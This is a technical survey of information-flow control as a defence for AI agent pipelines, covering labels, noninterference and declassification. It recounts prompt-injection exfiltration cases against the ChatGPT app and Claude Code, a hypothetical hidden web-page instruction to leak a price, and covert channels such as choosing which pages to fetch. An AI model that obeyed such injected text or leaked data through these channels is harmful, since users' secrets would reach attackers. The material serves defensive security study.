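# Declassification and label propagation in information-flow control for multi-step AI pipelines

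## Labels, flows and the steps of an AI pipeline

Information-flow control is a branch of computer security concerned with where data goes after a program reads it. An information-flow control system labels each piece of data, works out the label of everything computed from it, and blocks any action that would send data where its label forbids. The idea comes from work on shared military computers in the 1970s. Security researchers now apply it to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses which files to open, which web pages to fetch and which messages to send. Label propagation carries labels from one step to the next. Declassification is a deliberate, permitted exception to these restrictions, which people need when, for example, they want to send a business partner part of a confidential document.

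### What an AI pipeline does

A language model takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software around it does everything else, and an AI pipeline is the chain of steps this software runs. In retrieval, the software searches a store of documents and pastes relevant passages into the model's input. In a model call, it sends the assembled text to the model and receives text back. In a tool call, it runs a function specified in the model's output, such as one that sends an email to a given address. A memory write stores text for later sessions. In a handover, one agent passes text to another, which continues with its own model and tools.

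*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that connects these steps. The software keeps a conversation history, which begins with the developer's instructions and the user's request. On each turn, it converts the whole history into a single string and sends that to the model, which produces either a final response or a tool request. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the result to the history and starts the next turn.

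Two features of this loop matter for security. The model can only request an action, so other software can always check the action before it happens. But a web page that arrives on the third turn goes into the same string as the user's instructions and stays there for every later turn.

### Prompt injection, and what access control leaves open

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with no reliable boundary between them.

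*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, analyses eleven attacks on real products. In one, a malicious document or website caused the ChatGPT app for macOS to store an attacker's instructions in its long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server in the address of an invisible image. In another, text in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys from a local file and pass them to ping, a network command whose name lookup carried the keys out. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but its developers had exempted ping.

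Access control would not have helped much with the keys, because the agent could read that file as part of its normal work. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) observes that most access control governs "immediate access" to an object and not the paths that data can take afterwards. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example. Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Dick can copy the contents into a new file and, as its creator, share it with anyone, including Harry, without breaking a rule.

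In Sandhu's second version, Dick is loyal to Tom but uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly makes the copy and lets Harry read it. An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position as that editor, but the attack is easier because the attacker only has to put text on a web page, whereas Harry had to supply the program. A permission check at the moment of reading cannot catch either case. Denning concluded that a practical system needs to control both who may read data and where the data may go next.

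### Labels, order and join

A label has a confidentiality part, which records who may read the data, and an integrity part, which records how far the data's origin deserves trust. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which builds agents on an existing programming library for information-flow control, phrases these as "who may observe this data?" and "what sources influenced this data?"

Labels are useful only with an order on them. The notation x ⊑ y means that data labelled x may flow to a place labelled y, so a higher label is always a more restricted one. Denning derived the properties of this order from what programs can do:

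- Every label must satisfy x ⊑ x, since copying a value onto itself reveals nothing.
- If x ⊑ y and y ⊑ z, then x ⊑ z. A program can copy a value from the first place to the second and then to the third, so a rule against the direct route would be empty.
- If x ⊑ y and y ⊑ x, then x and y are the same label under two names, and one of them is redundant.

Labels also need a join, x ⊔ y, which is the least label at or above both x and y. Anything computed from data labelled x and data labelled y takes the label x ⊔ y. Because this label is at or above both, combining the inputs does not remove either one's restrictions. It is the least such label because, if two values may each flow separately to the same place, a program could copy both there and multiply them on arrival, so it would be inconsistent to forbid the product from going there directly. A set of labels with such an order and join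 is, for present purposes, a lattice. (Mathematicians also require a greatest label below any two, but Costa and colleagues point out that they do not use it themselves.) A pipeline that has read fifty documents can join their labels in any order and get the same result.

The smallest useful lattice for confidentiality has two points, L for public and H for secret, with L ⊑ H. The smallest for integrity has T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Untrusted data is at the top because its use is more restricted. It must be kept out of decisions that matter, while trusted data may go anywhere.

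Combining the two gives a product lattice of four labels. (T, L), trusted and public, is at the bottom, and (U, H), untrusted and secret, is at the top. (T, H) and (U, L) lie between them, and neither may flow to the other. Their join is (U, H), so a text that draws on a secret memo and an anonymous web page carries the restrictions of both.

Two points are often too coarse, since a document may be secret from one person and not from another. Costa and colleagues therefore also use sets of readers as confidentiality labels. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text that draws on both:

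{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The join of two sets of permitted readers is their intersection, and the smaller set is the higher label. For integrity, the labels are sets of possible writers and the join is the union, because anyone who could have written either input could have influenced the result. Such lattices can grow fast, since n people give 2ⁿ sets of readers, but most of the labels go unused in practice. Sandhu cites a lattice drawn from military practice that used 21 of the 1,024 labels allowed by its four secrecy levels and eight project categories.

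Two other models from the 1970s turn an order of this kind into rules for reading and writing. The Bell–LaPadula model, from 1973, protects confidentiality by letting a process read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it. Biba's model, set out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), protects integrity by reversing these rules, so that low-integrity data cannot reach a high-integrity object. Biba put high integrity at the top of his lattice. Sandhu showed that inverting the lattice makes no substantive difference and lets a single product lattice enforce both models, with every permitted flow running upward. Agent researchers have kept that arrangement. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for AI agents, for example, uses the same two-point lattices and reader sets.

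The ban on writing downward is the less obvious half of Bell–LaPadula. Bell (1974) explained in *Secure Computer Systems* that a process that reads a secret file while writing to a public one might put some of the secret into the public file. The public file's label would then no longer match its contents, and every later decision based on that label would be wrong. Bell exempted only processes shown not to mix data in this way. A language model open to prompt injection seems unlikely to qualify for that exemption.

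### Sources, sinks and the trusted computing base

A source is a point where data enters the pipeline, and a sink is a point where data leaves it or causes an effect. User messages, retrieved files and fetched pages come from sources, while outgoing emails, shell commands and payments go to sinks. Some steps are both. A web search returns public, untrusted text, but it also sends the query to an outside server, so an agent that has just read something secret can leak it in the query. Memory is a sink when the agent writes to it and a source when a later session reads it. The attack on the ChatGPT app persisted beyond the conversation in which it began by using memory in this way. In the ping case, the developers had overlooked a sink.

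Data in the middle of a pipeline takes whatever label the join produces, but sinks generally need fixed labels. Denning explained that if a user's label rose to match whatever the user read, an unclassified user could become cleared for top secret by opening a top secret file. An outside mailbox also needs a fixed label, because sending a secret to it does not make its owner an authorised reader.

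The check happens at the sink, just before a tool runs. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential action only if the join of the labels on the tool request and all its arguments is trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data into a channel only if everyone who reads that channel is permitted to read the data. The confidentiality policy alone does not stop prompt injection, since an injected instruction can still trigger a message, but it limits the damage to disclosures that the labels already allow.

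The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for all of this to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves the model out of that set and treats the model as a possible attacker. The set contains the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy, the labels, the machinery that propagates them, and the reference monitor, which permits or refuses each action. In 1977, MITRE listed the requirements for a reference monitor: every access must go through it, nobody without authority may alter it, and its designers must be able to prove that it enforces the policy.

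Costa and colleagues trust somewhat more. Their threat model assumes that nobody has tampered with the model, the developer's instructions or the tool descriptions, but that the model can still be manipulated by what it later reads. This boundary matters in practice because a pipeline that uses a language model to assign labels puts a language model back inside the trusted computing base.

### A contract, a web page and an email

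Suppose a user at a company asks an agent to read a confidential contract file and a supplier's public web page, and to email a summary to the supplier. The company's staff wrote the file, and only the user and the company's lawyer may read it. It contains delivery dates, which the user wants the supplier to confirm, and an internal note of the highest price the company would accept at renewal. The user typed the supplier's address into the request.

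| Item | Role | Label | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request, with the address | Source | (T, L) | Anyone |
| The contract file | Source | (T, H) | User, lawyer |
| The supplier's web page | Source | (U, L) | Anyone |
| The summary | Computed from all three | (U, H) | User, lawyer |
| The email to the supplier | Sink | Accepts only (T, L) | The supplier receives it |

The summary has the top label, and the email fails both checks. It fails the confidentiality check because the supplier is not a permitted reader, and the integrity check because text from the web page could have influenced the decision to send the email or its wording. The two failures are independent. If the agent had read only the contract, the summary would be labeled (T, H) and the email would fail only the confidentiality check. Reading only the web page would give the summary the label (U, L), and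 the email would fail only the integrity check.

Suppose the page contains a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells AI assistants to include the customer's maximum price in any correspondence. If the agent complies, the price note flows from the contract to the supplier. The monitor should block that flow, as it should block any message that the page causes the agent to send to a third address. The delivery dates also flow from the contract to the supplier, but the user may well want to permit this. Yet a summary with the dates and a summary with the price carry the same label, because a label records the text's source, not its content. No refinement of the lattice will separate them while the whole file has one label. Sending the dates therefore requires a declassification, which is a decision by somebody that they may be released.

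Before agents, the user would have made this decision without noticing. Sandhu explains that the rule against writing downward applies to programs, not people. Someone with a secret clearance may write an unclassified letter because the system trusts that person to leave the secrets out. Now the agent writes the letter, and it has read the supplier's web page, which may influence what it includes.

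Whether information-flow control can help this user depends on what it guarantees when every label is right, how labels pass through a model call, and what it still guarantees when labels are wrong or missing. The classical ideal is noninterference, under which a change in the secret inputs changes nothing that an outsider can see. Releasing the delivery dates already departs from that ideal. In a model call, every passage in the input may have influenced every sentence of the output. Joining all the input labels is safe, but it leads to label creep, a build-up of restrictions that ends with the agent unable to do anything useful. MITRE made its own integrity guarantee conditional on correct labels, calling it "true only to the extent that integrity levels are properly assigned". A military file store had security officers to assign them, but on a company's shared drive the contract's label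 may be a fallible classifier's guess, or the contract may have no label.

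## Noninterference: what it promises and what it leaves out

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, is the strongest guarantee that information-flow control can aim for if every label in a pipeline is right. *Formalization of security* (Barthe, 2026) treats the field's two baseline policies as instances of it: secrets must not flow to public places, and untrusted data must not flow to trusted ones.

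### Comparing two runs

The definition compares two runs of the same program. Take an observer who can read every variable labelled L and none labelled H. Two starting memories m₁ and m₂ are low-equivalent, written m₁ =ʟ m₂, if every L variable has the same value in both. The H variables may differ in any way. A program P is noninterfering if, for every such pair,

m₁ =ʟ m₂ implies P(m₁) =ʟ P(m₂)

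Here, a run that never finishes counts as a distinct result. The observer learns nothing about the secrets, because any other secrets would have produced the same visible result. A lattice with more than two levels needs one such condition for each level. The integrity version replaces "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted".

Let `price` be secret and `public` be visible to everyone. This program fails:

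```
x := price
x := x + 1
public := x
```

A price of 100 leaves 101 in `public`, and a price of 200 leaves 201. The next program passes, because `public` ends as 0 whatever the price was:

```
x := price
x := 0
public := x
```

Both programs copy `price` into `x` and `x` into `public`, so a rule based only on which variables are copied into which would reject both. A system that updates labels after each assignment can distinguish them, because it gives `x` the label H on the first line and, in the second program, returns it to L when a constant overwrites the secret.

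A single run cannot show that a program violates noninterference. If `public` ends as 101, the program may have copied the price, or it may write 101 every time. Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, point out that noninterference is therefore not a safety property, which a monitor could enforce exactly by watching one run. Practical monitors enforce a stricter rule that implies noninterference, so they stop some harmless programs. For proving noninterference, Goguen and Meseguer later developed a method called unwinding, which, as Barthe explains, reduces a claim about whole runs to simpler claims about single steps.

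### Explicit and implicit flows

In an explicit flow, a program copies secret data or computes with it, as in `public := price`. In an implicit flow, the secret decides which instruction runs:

```
if price > 1000 then public := 1
```

The constant 1 is not secret, but storing it in `public` reveals that the price is above 1000. An agent leaks information in the same way if it reads the contract from the earlier example and emails the supplier "yes" only when the company's maximum price is above a million, even though it copies no text from the contract.

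To catch implicit flows, a monitor keeps a program-counter label, which is the label of the decisions that led to the current step. It starts at L, rises to H inside a branch whose condition is secret, and returns to its previous value when the branch ends. At each assignment, the monitor gives the variable the join of the labels on the right-hand side and the program-counter label. In the example, it would label `public` H and block a later attempt to show it to an outsider.

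### The assignment that never ran

That rule has a hole, which J. S. Fenton described in 1974 and Denning restated for ordinary programs. Austin and Flanagan, in *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis*, work through a version in which `x` is secret and everything else starts public:

```
y := true
z := true
if x then y := false
if y then z := false
return z
```

The program returns the value of `x`. The table follows the labels under the rule just described and under a stricter rule called no-sensitive-upgrade.

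| Step | x is false, either rule | x is true, simple rule | x is true, no-sensitive-upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two lines | y and z are true, L | y and z are true, L | y and z are true, L |
| `if x then y := false` | Skipped, y stays true, L | y becomes false, H | The run stops |
| `if y then z := false` | z becomes false, L | Skipped, z stays true, L | |
| Result | false, L | true, L | None |

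Under the simple rule, `z` equals the secret in both runs but has a public label. When `x` is false, the missing assignment to `y` reveals that, but the monitor raises a label only when an assignment happens. Static analysis, which examines the whole program before it runs, would have raised the label of `y` regardless of which branch ran.

Russo and Sabelfeld proved that a purely dynamic monitor, which ignores both the code still to come and the code in branches that the run does not take, cannot prevent this leak without rejecting some programs that a standard static analysis accepts. Suppose the monitor must accept all of those programs. If an instruction that does nothing replaces `y := false` above, the new program is harmless and always returns false, so the monitor must let it run. When `x` is false, the monitor cannot distinguish this program from the original, so it must let the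 original return false too. If the do-nothing instruction replaces `z := false` instead, the program always returns true, and the monitor must let it run as well. When `x` is true, the monitor cannot distinguish this program from the original, so it must let the original return true. The original's result therefore reveals `x`.

So a sound monitor of this kind has to stop some programs that static analysis would accept. *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) showed that run-time checks alone can guarantee a form of noninterference. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule permits an assignment only if the program-counter label may flow to the variable's current label. A secret branch therefore cannot write to a public variable, even if the write would make the variable secret. In the example, the program now stops at `y := false` when `x` is true and still returns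 false when `x` is false, so no run returns true.

The rule also stops some harmless programs. Suppose a program changes `y` in a secret branch, then sets it back to true before returning it. The result is always true, but the rule still stops the run when `x` is true. Austin and Flanagan later relaxed the rule by adding a third label for partially leaked data. The monitor allows such data and stops the program only at a sensitive use, such as branching on it. This lets the harmless program finish and still stops the leaking one, though one line later than under the original rule.

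### The same flaw in an AI agent

CaMeL is a defence against prompt injection in which a language model writes a program for the user's task, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking labels. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found Fenton's flaw in that interpreter. CaMeL keeps a program-counter label, so it blocks an email sent directly from inside a branch that depends on a customer's account balance. But it raises a variable's label only on the branch that the run takes. A program can use the balance to decide whether to assign a new value to a public variable. If the assignment is skipped, the variable keeps its public label, and the program can then branch on it and send the email. An attacker would have to get such a program written, which CaMeL makes difficult by keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the code,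 but the label tracking itself does not prevent the leak.

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to rule out this class of error. LLMbda labels every value and also the conversation with the model, because later steps can read the conversation as a memory. One of their examples recreates Fenton's program with prompts. The program first prompts the model to remember that x is false. If a secret is true, it then prompts the model to set x to true. Finally, it prompts the model for the value of x. LLMbda applies no-sensitive-upgrade to the chat history and blocks the second prompt, because the program-counter label is secret and the conversation's label is public.

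### What a stopped run reveals

Stopping a run also reveals information. Under no-sensitive-upgrade, Fenton's program returns false for one value of `x` and nothing for the other, so an observer who notices the missing output learns `x`. The rule does guarantee termination-insensitive noninterference, which means that if two runs start from low-equivalent memories and both finish, their results are low-equivalent. For an observer who sees only the initial and final memory, *Generalizing Permissive-Upgrade in Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (2015) puts the leak allowed by this guarantee at one bit, including what is revealed when the monitor's own check stops the run.

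Security researchers accept this gap because it is hard to close. Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022), in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, note that the weaker property is easy to check and allows loops whose termination may depend on a secret. Under the full property, a program that loops on a secret could not safely take any public action afterwards unless someone proved that the loop always ends. Bay and Askarov (2020), in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, describe a news widget that keeps a secret count of its runs and contacts a server on every tenth one. The server may never answer, so nobody can prove that the widget will finish. Agents that fetch web pages and call remote models have the same problem at almost every step.

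The leak can also be much larger than one bit. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, and hangs when it reaches the secret price, reveals the whole price. Bay and Askarov report a consensus that the weaker property suits trusted code, where the aim is to prevent accidental leaks, and that untrusted code needs a version that also covers progress or timing. Code written by a model that has read an attacker's web page seems to count as untrusted. For systems that mix trusted and untrusted code, Bay and Askarov propose treating the leak as a declassification and allowing it only in marked blocks of code, which need explicit authority.

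A further leak in CaMeL shows that repetition also defeats the one-bit limit. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure and doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so, as Garby and colleagues point out, a loop that adapts each attempt to the previous outcome can extract the entire secret one bit at a time. Even a perfect interpreter would not have prevented this, because the loop is outside it. In their own agent, the loop is inside the tracked language and tries the program on made-up data until it works, so failures during these trials don't depend on any secret.

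### Explicit secrecy, and why FIDES stops there

Explicit secrecy, which Costa and colleagues adopt for their agent system FIDES, guarantees even less. Suppose a run starting from a data store d₁ makes a sequence of tool calls, and let g be the function that applies those calls to any data store and returns the updated one. Explicit secrecy requires that g(d₁) =ʟ g(d₂) for every d₂ that is low-equivalent to d₁. This requirement keeps the sequence of calls fixed while the secrets vary, so it does not cover cases where different secrets would have led to a different sequence.

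Take a program that sets `public` to 1 if a secret is true and to 0 otherwise. One path always writes 1 and the other always writes 0, so each passes on its own, although the program reveals the secret completely. Four small programs show how the guarantees differ:

| Program | Noninterference | Termination-insensitive | Explicit secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `public := secret` | Fails | Fails | Fails |
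| `if secret then public := 1 else public := 0` | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| `while secret do skip; public := 0` | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| `x := secret; x := 0; public := x` | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer something from the agent's decisions. They argue that noninterference would be "too restrictive", because in effect it would forbid any tool call with public effects after any call that may read a secret. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for phones, make the same trade-off.

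The argument has some force for an agent with a single conversation history. Once the contract is in that history, every later decision may depend on it, so the program-counter label is never lowered again. But covering implicit flows would restrict the agent less than this suggests, because in FIDES any argument the model writes after reading the contract already carries the contract's label, and the confidentiality policy keeps it out of public channels. Covering implicit flows would also block calls with no arguments and calls whose arguments come from public data stored outside the history.

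In LLMbda, a program can fork the conversation, let the model read a secret in the copy, then discard the copy. The answer keeps its secret label, but the original conversation stays public, so the agent can continue. With information-flow checks always on, an agent that Garby and colleagues built completed 36 of 48 runs in a banking test, compared with 32 for CaMeL with its checks off. This is decent evidence that an agent can track implicit flows and remain useful. It is weaker evidence about secrets, because the labels and checks in the test mostly concerned trust, and the agent could make declared exceptions to them.

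*GIF* (2026), which proposes measuring how much information passes through a model call, makes a different case against noninterference. Any token in a model's input may weakly affect any later token, so an analysis that requires zero flow becomes either overly conservative or too expensive to compute. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants precise labels inside a model call, but a system can still achieve noninterference by joining all the input labels and accepting the restrictions that follow.

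These drawbacks must be weighed against what an attacker could do with the paths that explicit secrecy ignores. If an agent can fetch any of eight pages on an outside server, each choice can reveal three bits to the server's owner. Seven fetches are enough to transmit any whole-number price up to two million, and none needs to contain text from the contract. The integrity policy in FIDES limits this attack by blocking consequential calls once injected text has made the history untrusted, but only if the developer has classified page fetches as consequential.

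### Why language models need a probabilistic version

Costa and colleagues also assume a deterministic model, which always gives the same reply to the same conversation. But language models usually sample their replies at random, so two runs may differ in their public output by chance, whether or not their secrets differ. For these models, noninterference has to mean that low-equivalent inputs give the observer the same probability distribution over results.

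Runs that don't finish complicate this. If an agent fails to finish 20% of the time, the probabilities of its possible results add up to only 0.8 and form what is called a subdistribution. In LLMbda, the missing 0.2 includes runs that a label check stopped.

Garby and colleagues tried the obvious repair, comparing only the runs that finish, and found it incorrect. For example, a program might flip a fair public coin, hang if the secret is true and the coin shows tails, and otherwise print the result. Among finished runs, the probability of heads is one half when the secret is false and one when it is true, so the repaired definition would reject the program. A termination-insensitive definition should accept it, because the program leaks information only by failing to finish.

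Their definition uses compatibility instead. Two subdistributions μ and ν over visible results are compatible if some third subdistribution ω, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both for every result:

μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every result q, with Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

The smallest candidate for ω takes the larger of the two probabilities for each result, so the two distributions are compatible if those maxima add up to at most 1. If an agent says yes with probability 0.50 and no with probability 0.30 under one secret, and 0.40 and 0.45 under another, the maxima add up to 0.95. The two are therefore compatible, because both could come from the same behaviour with different runs cut short. If the agent always finished and said yes 60% of the time under one secret and 40% under the other, the maxima would add up to 1.2, and cutting runs short could not explain the difference.

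Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference requires that any two inputs that look the same to an observer give that observer compatible subdistributions. If the model is deterministic, this reduces to the ordinary termination-insensitive property. If every run finishes, the distributions must be equal. Garby and colleagues reached the definition through a general method by Hunt, Sands and Stucki, then found that Geoffrey Smith and Rafael Alpízar had proposed essentially the same property in 2011 for programs that flip coins.

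### How much can still leak

The definition also limits how far the visible results can differ. Write div(μ) for the probability that a run does not finish, and measure the difference between two subdistributions by their statistical distance, which is half the sum of |μ(q) − ν(q)| over all results. For compatible μ and ν,

distance(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2

For any two numbers a and b, |a − b| = 2 max(a, b) − a − b. We apply this to the probabilities that μ and ν assign to each result, then sum over all results. The maxima sum to at most 1, and the probabilities sum to 1 − div(μ) and 1 − div(ν), so the absolute differences sum to at most div(μ) + div(ν). The distance is half that sum, so it is at most (div(μ) + div(ν))/2. In the yes-or-no example, the distance is 0.125 and the bound is 0.175.

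The bound covers the results of finished runs but not what an observer can learn from a run that doesn't finish. A program in *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (2023) shows how much this can matter. On input 0 it always returns 0. On input 1 it returns 0 with probability 0.01 and otherwise never returns. The two subdistributions are compatible, and their distance and the bound are both 0.495. But an observer who waits, and guesses 1 whenever nothing arrives, is right every time for input 0 and 99% of the time for input 1.

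The strength of an agent's guarantee therefore depends on how often its runs complete. If label checks stop 2% of runs under one secret and 6% under another, the visible results can differ by at most 0.04. If the checks stop half of the agent's runs, the bound is too weak to mean much. Label creep is usually criticized for making systems less useful, but it also weakens the security guarantee.

### The machine-checked proof

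Garby and colleagues prove that every LLMbda program has this property for every observer (Theorem 1). They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The hard part is finding ω for two runs whose secret parts may do completely different things. To do this, they define a second, imaginary way of executing the same program. Whenever a label rises above the observer's level, the imaginary execution skips that part of the computation and returns an empty value instead.

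Skipping never makes a run less likely to finish, so every visible result is at least as probable in the imaginary execution as in the real one. Inputs that look the same to the observer give identical results in the imaginary execution, which skips everything that could differ. The probabilities of these results add up to at most 1. The imaginary results can therefore serve as ω for both real runs.

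The proof covers programs that a model writes while the agent is running. LLMbda runs such code with its program-counter label set to the label of the conversation that produced it, so nothing the code computes can have a lower label. The theorem holds whatever the model replies, even if an attacker controls the model completely. A related theorem shows that deliberately marking data as trusted cannot be used to leak secrets.

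Garby and colleagues also proved that their interpreter, the program that calls the model, matches the mathematical description. The proof assumes that each reply is a fresh random draw that depends only on the conversation so far. They acknowledge that the theory is also limited because it treats all data sources as part of the program, whereas real tools act on a world outside it. Someone still has to label what those tools return and put the checks in the right places.

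### What none of these guarantees cover

All of these definitions compare what an observer can see, so each must specify what that includes. Costa and colleagues leave out timing and the length of network packets. An agent that takes longer to reply when a contract is long, or sends a larger encrypted message, reveals something about the contract without violating explicit secrecy. LLMbda's theorem also omits timing, because it covers only final results. Russo and Sabelfeld set aside covert channels, which are means of communication not designed for that purpose, such as the load on a shared processor. Stricter definitions include timing, but a system that satisfied them could not let a secret affect how long any visible action took.

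These guarantees don't cover a model's mistakes either. Costa and colleagues note that even when all the data is trusted, a model may misread the user's intentions or make unnecessary tool calls, with consequences as bad as an attack. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice for 1,500 euros and the model writes 15,000, the wrong amount is labeled trusted because the request and the invoice are both trusted, so the payment passes every check and goes through.

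## Declassification: permitted release and what remains guaranteed

Many useful programs violate noninterference by design. A login page compares a typed guess with a stored password, so its answer depends on a secret, and even a refusal rules out one password. A program that publishes a department's average salary violates it because changing one salary changes the average. The agent in the earlier example does so for the same reason if it sends the supplier the delivery dates from the confidential contract. Better labels would not help, because in each case secret information does reach an outsider, as the program's operators intend.

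Declassification makes an exception for such a flow. In the programs below, `declassify(e)` computes the value of expression e and gives it the label L. It changes only the label, so the program computes the same values with or without it. The main worry in Sabelfeld and Sands's *Declassification* (2009) is that an attacker may use the permitted release to extract more information than anyone intended.

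Endorsement, the matching operation for integrity, treats untrusted data as trusted. The agent's summary, labeled (U, H), needs both operations before it can go to the supplier, because declassification alone leaves it at (U, L) and endorsement alone leaves it at (T, H). A user can declassify a text after judging that the supplier may know its contents, but endorsing it requires a reason to trust its source, such as a valid digital signature.

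Broberg, van Delft and Sands (2015) point out in *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* that "declassification" covers two operations. Relabelling lowers the label on the data itself, as when an archive opens a secret file to the public. A copying release creates a copy with a lower label and leaves the original unchanged. The email needs a copying release, because the dates go to the supplier while the contract stays confidential.

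### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification policies by what is released, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when it happens. A policy that covers only one of these can still allow a serious leak.

Suppose a shop's policy allows it to log at most four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. The policy limits how many digits are logged each time but not who chooses them, so an attacker who requests different digits on each of four purchases obtains all sixteen.

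A "who" policy can tie release to ownership. In the decentralised label model of Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov, each label records the data's owners, and an owner may release the data. In a related mechanism from Bay and Askarov, code must present an authority value to declassify anything. Authority at level a permits a release from level x to level y if x ⊑ y ⊔ a. With three levels L ⊑ M ⊑ H, authority at M is enough to release M data to L, but not H data, because L ⊔ M is only M. A program can also give less trusted code a weakened authority. But an agent that holds the user's full authority may misread a request and send the whole contract, and a policy based on authority would allow it.

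"Where" policies come in two forms. One restricts the route between labels, so that secret data can reach the public only through a designated declassifier level. The other restricts the position in the code, so that only marked instructions can release data. Either form can ensure that all outgoing contract data passes through a single reviewed component, but that component could still release the price along with the dates.

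A typical "when" policy releases a software key only after the buyer's payment arrives. This policy does not prevent the program from releasing other secrets at the same time. The condition can create an implicit flow if it depends on a secret, such as the company's maximum price. Sabelfeld and Sands also count limits on how fast information is released as "when" policies, including definitions under which an attacker cannot learn a whole password in any realistic time.

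Six years later, Sands and two colleagues criticised this classification. Broberg and colleagues argue that the four dimensions differ in kind. "What" is largely independent of the others, "where" and "when" often coincide, and the two forms of "where" are "only remotely related at best". They propose sorting a policy into three layers first:

- The first layer is the set of flow relations that the system can ever use. Each relation lists which labels may flow to which.
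- The second is the rule that selects the relation in force at a given moment.
- The third is a policy on how that selection may change.

For the contract, the first layer might contain the normal relation and a wider one that also lets delivery dates flow to the supplier. The second would select the wider relation while the user's approval is active, and the third would let only the user give approval. "What" belongs to the first layer, "who", "when" and position in the code belong to the second and third, and routes between labels can appear in any of them. The criticism seems right, so the original four are more useful as a checklist than as a way to compare systems. The terms are not standard either. *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security* (Mastroeni, 2013) uses "who" for the attacker, and "where" and "when" for the points at which the attacker observes the program.

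### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, control what leaves by treating the expressions inside `declassify` as the policy. Suppose a program P contains the declassified expressions e₁, …, eₙ, and write eᵢ(m) for the value of eᵢ in the starting memory m. P satisfies delimited release if, for every pair of starting memories from which it finishes,

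m₁ =ʟ m₂ and eᵢ(m₁) = eᵢ(m₂) for every i implies P(m₁) =ʟ P(m₂)

The only addition to noninterference is a condition on the declassified expressions. An observer must not be able to tell two sets of secrets apart if they agree on the value of every declassified expression, but the public results may differ if the secrets disagree on any of these values. A program that contains no declassification must therefore satisfy ordinary termination-insensitive noninterference.

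Take three secret salaries and a program that publishes their average:

```
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)
```

Salaries of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 have an average of 3,000, and so do three salaries of 3,000. The program publishes 3,000 in both cases, as the definition requires. It also publishes the same result for any other two sets of salaries with equal averages, so it satisfies the definition.

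Now suppose someone rearranges the data first:

```
h2 := h1
h3 := h1
avg := declassify((h1 + h2 + h3) / 3)
```

The declassified expression is the same, but the program now publishes the first employee's salary. Delimited release rejects the program because it publishes 2,000 for the first set of salaries and 3,000 for the second, although both sets started with an average of 3,000. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack. The lecture slides *Dimensions of Declassification in Theory and Practice* include a harmless version that swaps two salaries before taking the average. Delimited release accepts that version because the swap leaves the average unchanged.

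The definition detects laundering because it evaluates each expression on the starting values, which is a design choice. If "the average" meant the average of the variables' values at the moment of release, the laundering program would comply. Lux and Mantel (2009) found that policies with similar notation can differ significantly in meaning.

To enforce delimited release, Sabelfeld and Myers check programs before they run and forbid any change to a variable that a later `declassify` uses. The check is sound but stricter than the definition, so it also rejects the harmless swap and a program that replaces a secret number with its parity (odd or even) and then declassifies the result.

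Attackers can also launder information by repeating a permitted release. Sabelfeld and Myers describe an electronic wallet that holds a secret balance and reveals only whether the balance covers the price of an item. An attacker first asks whether it covers 128. If the answer is yes, the program deducts 128 from the balance and adds it to a public total. The attacker repeats this with 64, 32 and so on down to 1. For a balance of 181, the answers are yes, no, yes, yes, no, yes, no, yes, and the public total ends at 181. A single purchase satisfies delimited release, but the loop does not, because two balances can give the same answer to the declared comparison and still produce different totals.

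The definition cannot express a policy that lets a program release either of two secrets but not both, because it assumes that every declassified expression becomes public. It also ignores how hard it is to recover a secret from a released value. A login system may declare that it releases a hash of the password, a scrambled form designed to be hard to reverse. If no two passwords share a hash, any two memories that agree on the hash also agree on the password. As Sabelfeld and Sands explain, the definition then allows the program to publish the password itself.

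For the contract, the declared expression would be the delivery dates. Two contracts with the same dates and different maximum prices would have to produce the same email, or the same distribution of emails if the model samples its replies. An agent whose model reads the whole contract before writing the email cannot guarantee this, because the price might affect the wording even if the email never mentions it. An agent could meet the requirement by extracting the dates with ordinary code and showing only those to the model that writes the email.

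If a model does the extraction, the developer might instead declassify whatever text it returns. This would satisfy the definition but guarantee very little, because the text could contain the price. A fixed output format that accepts only dates would narrow the release.

### Gradual release

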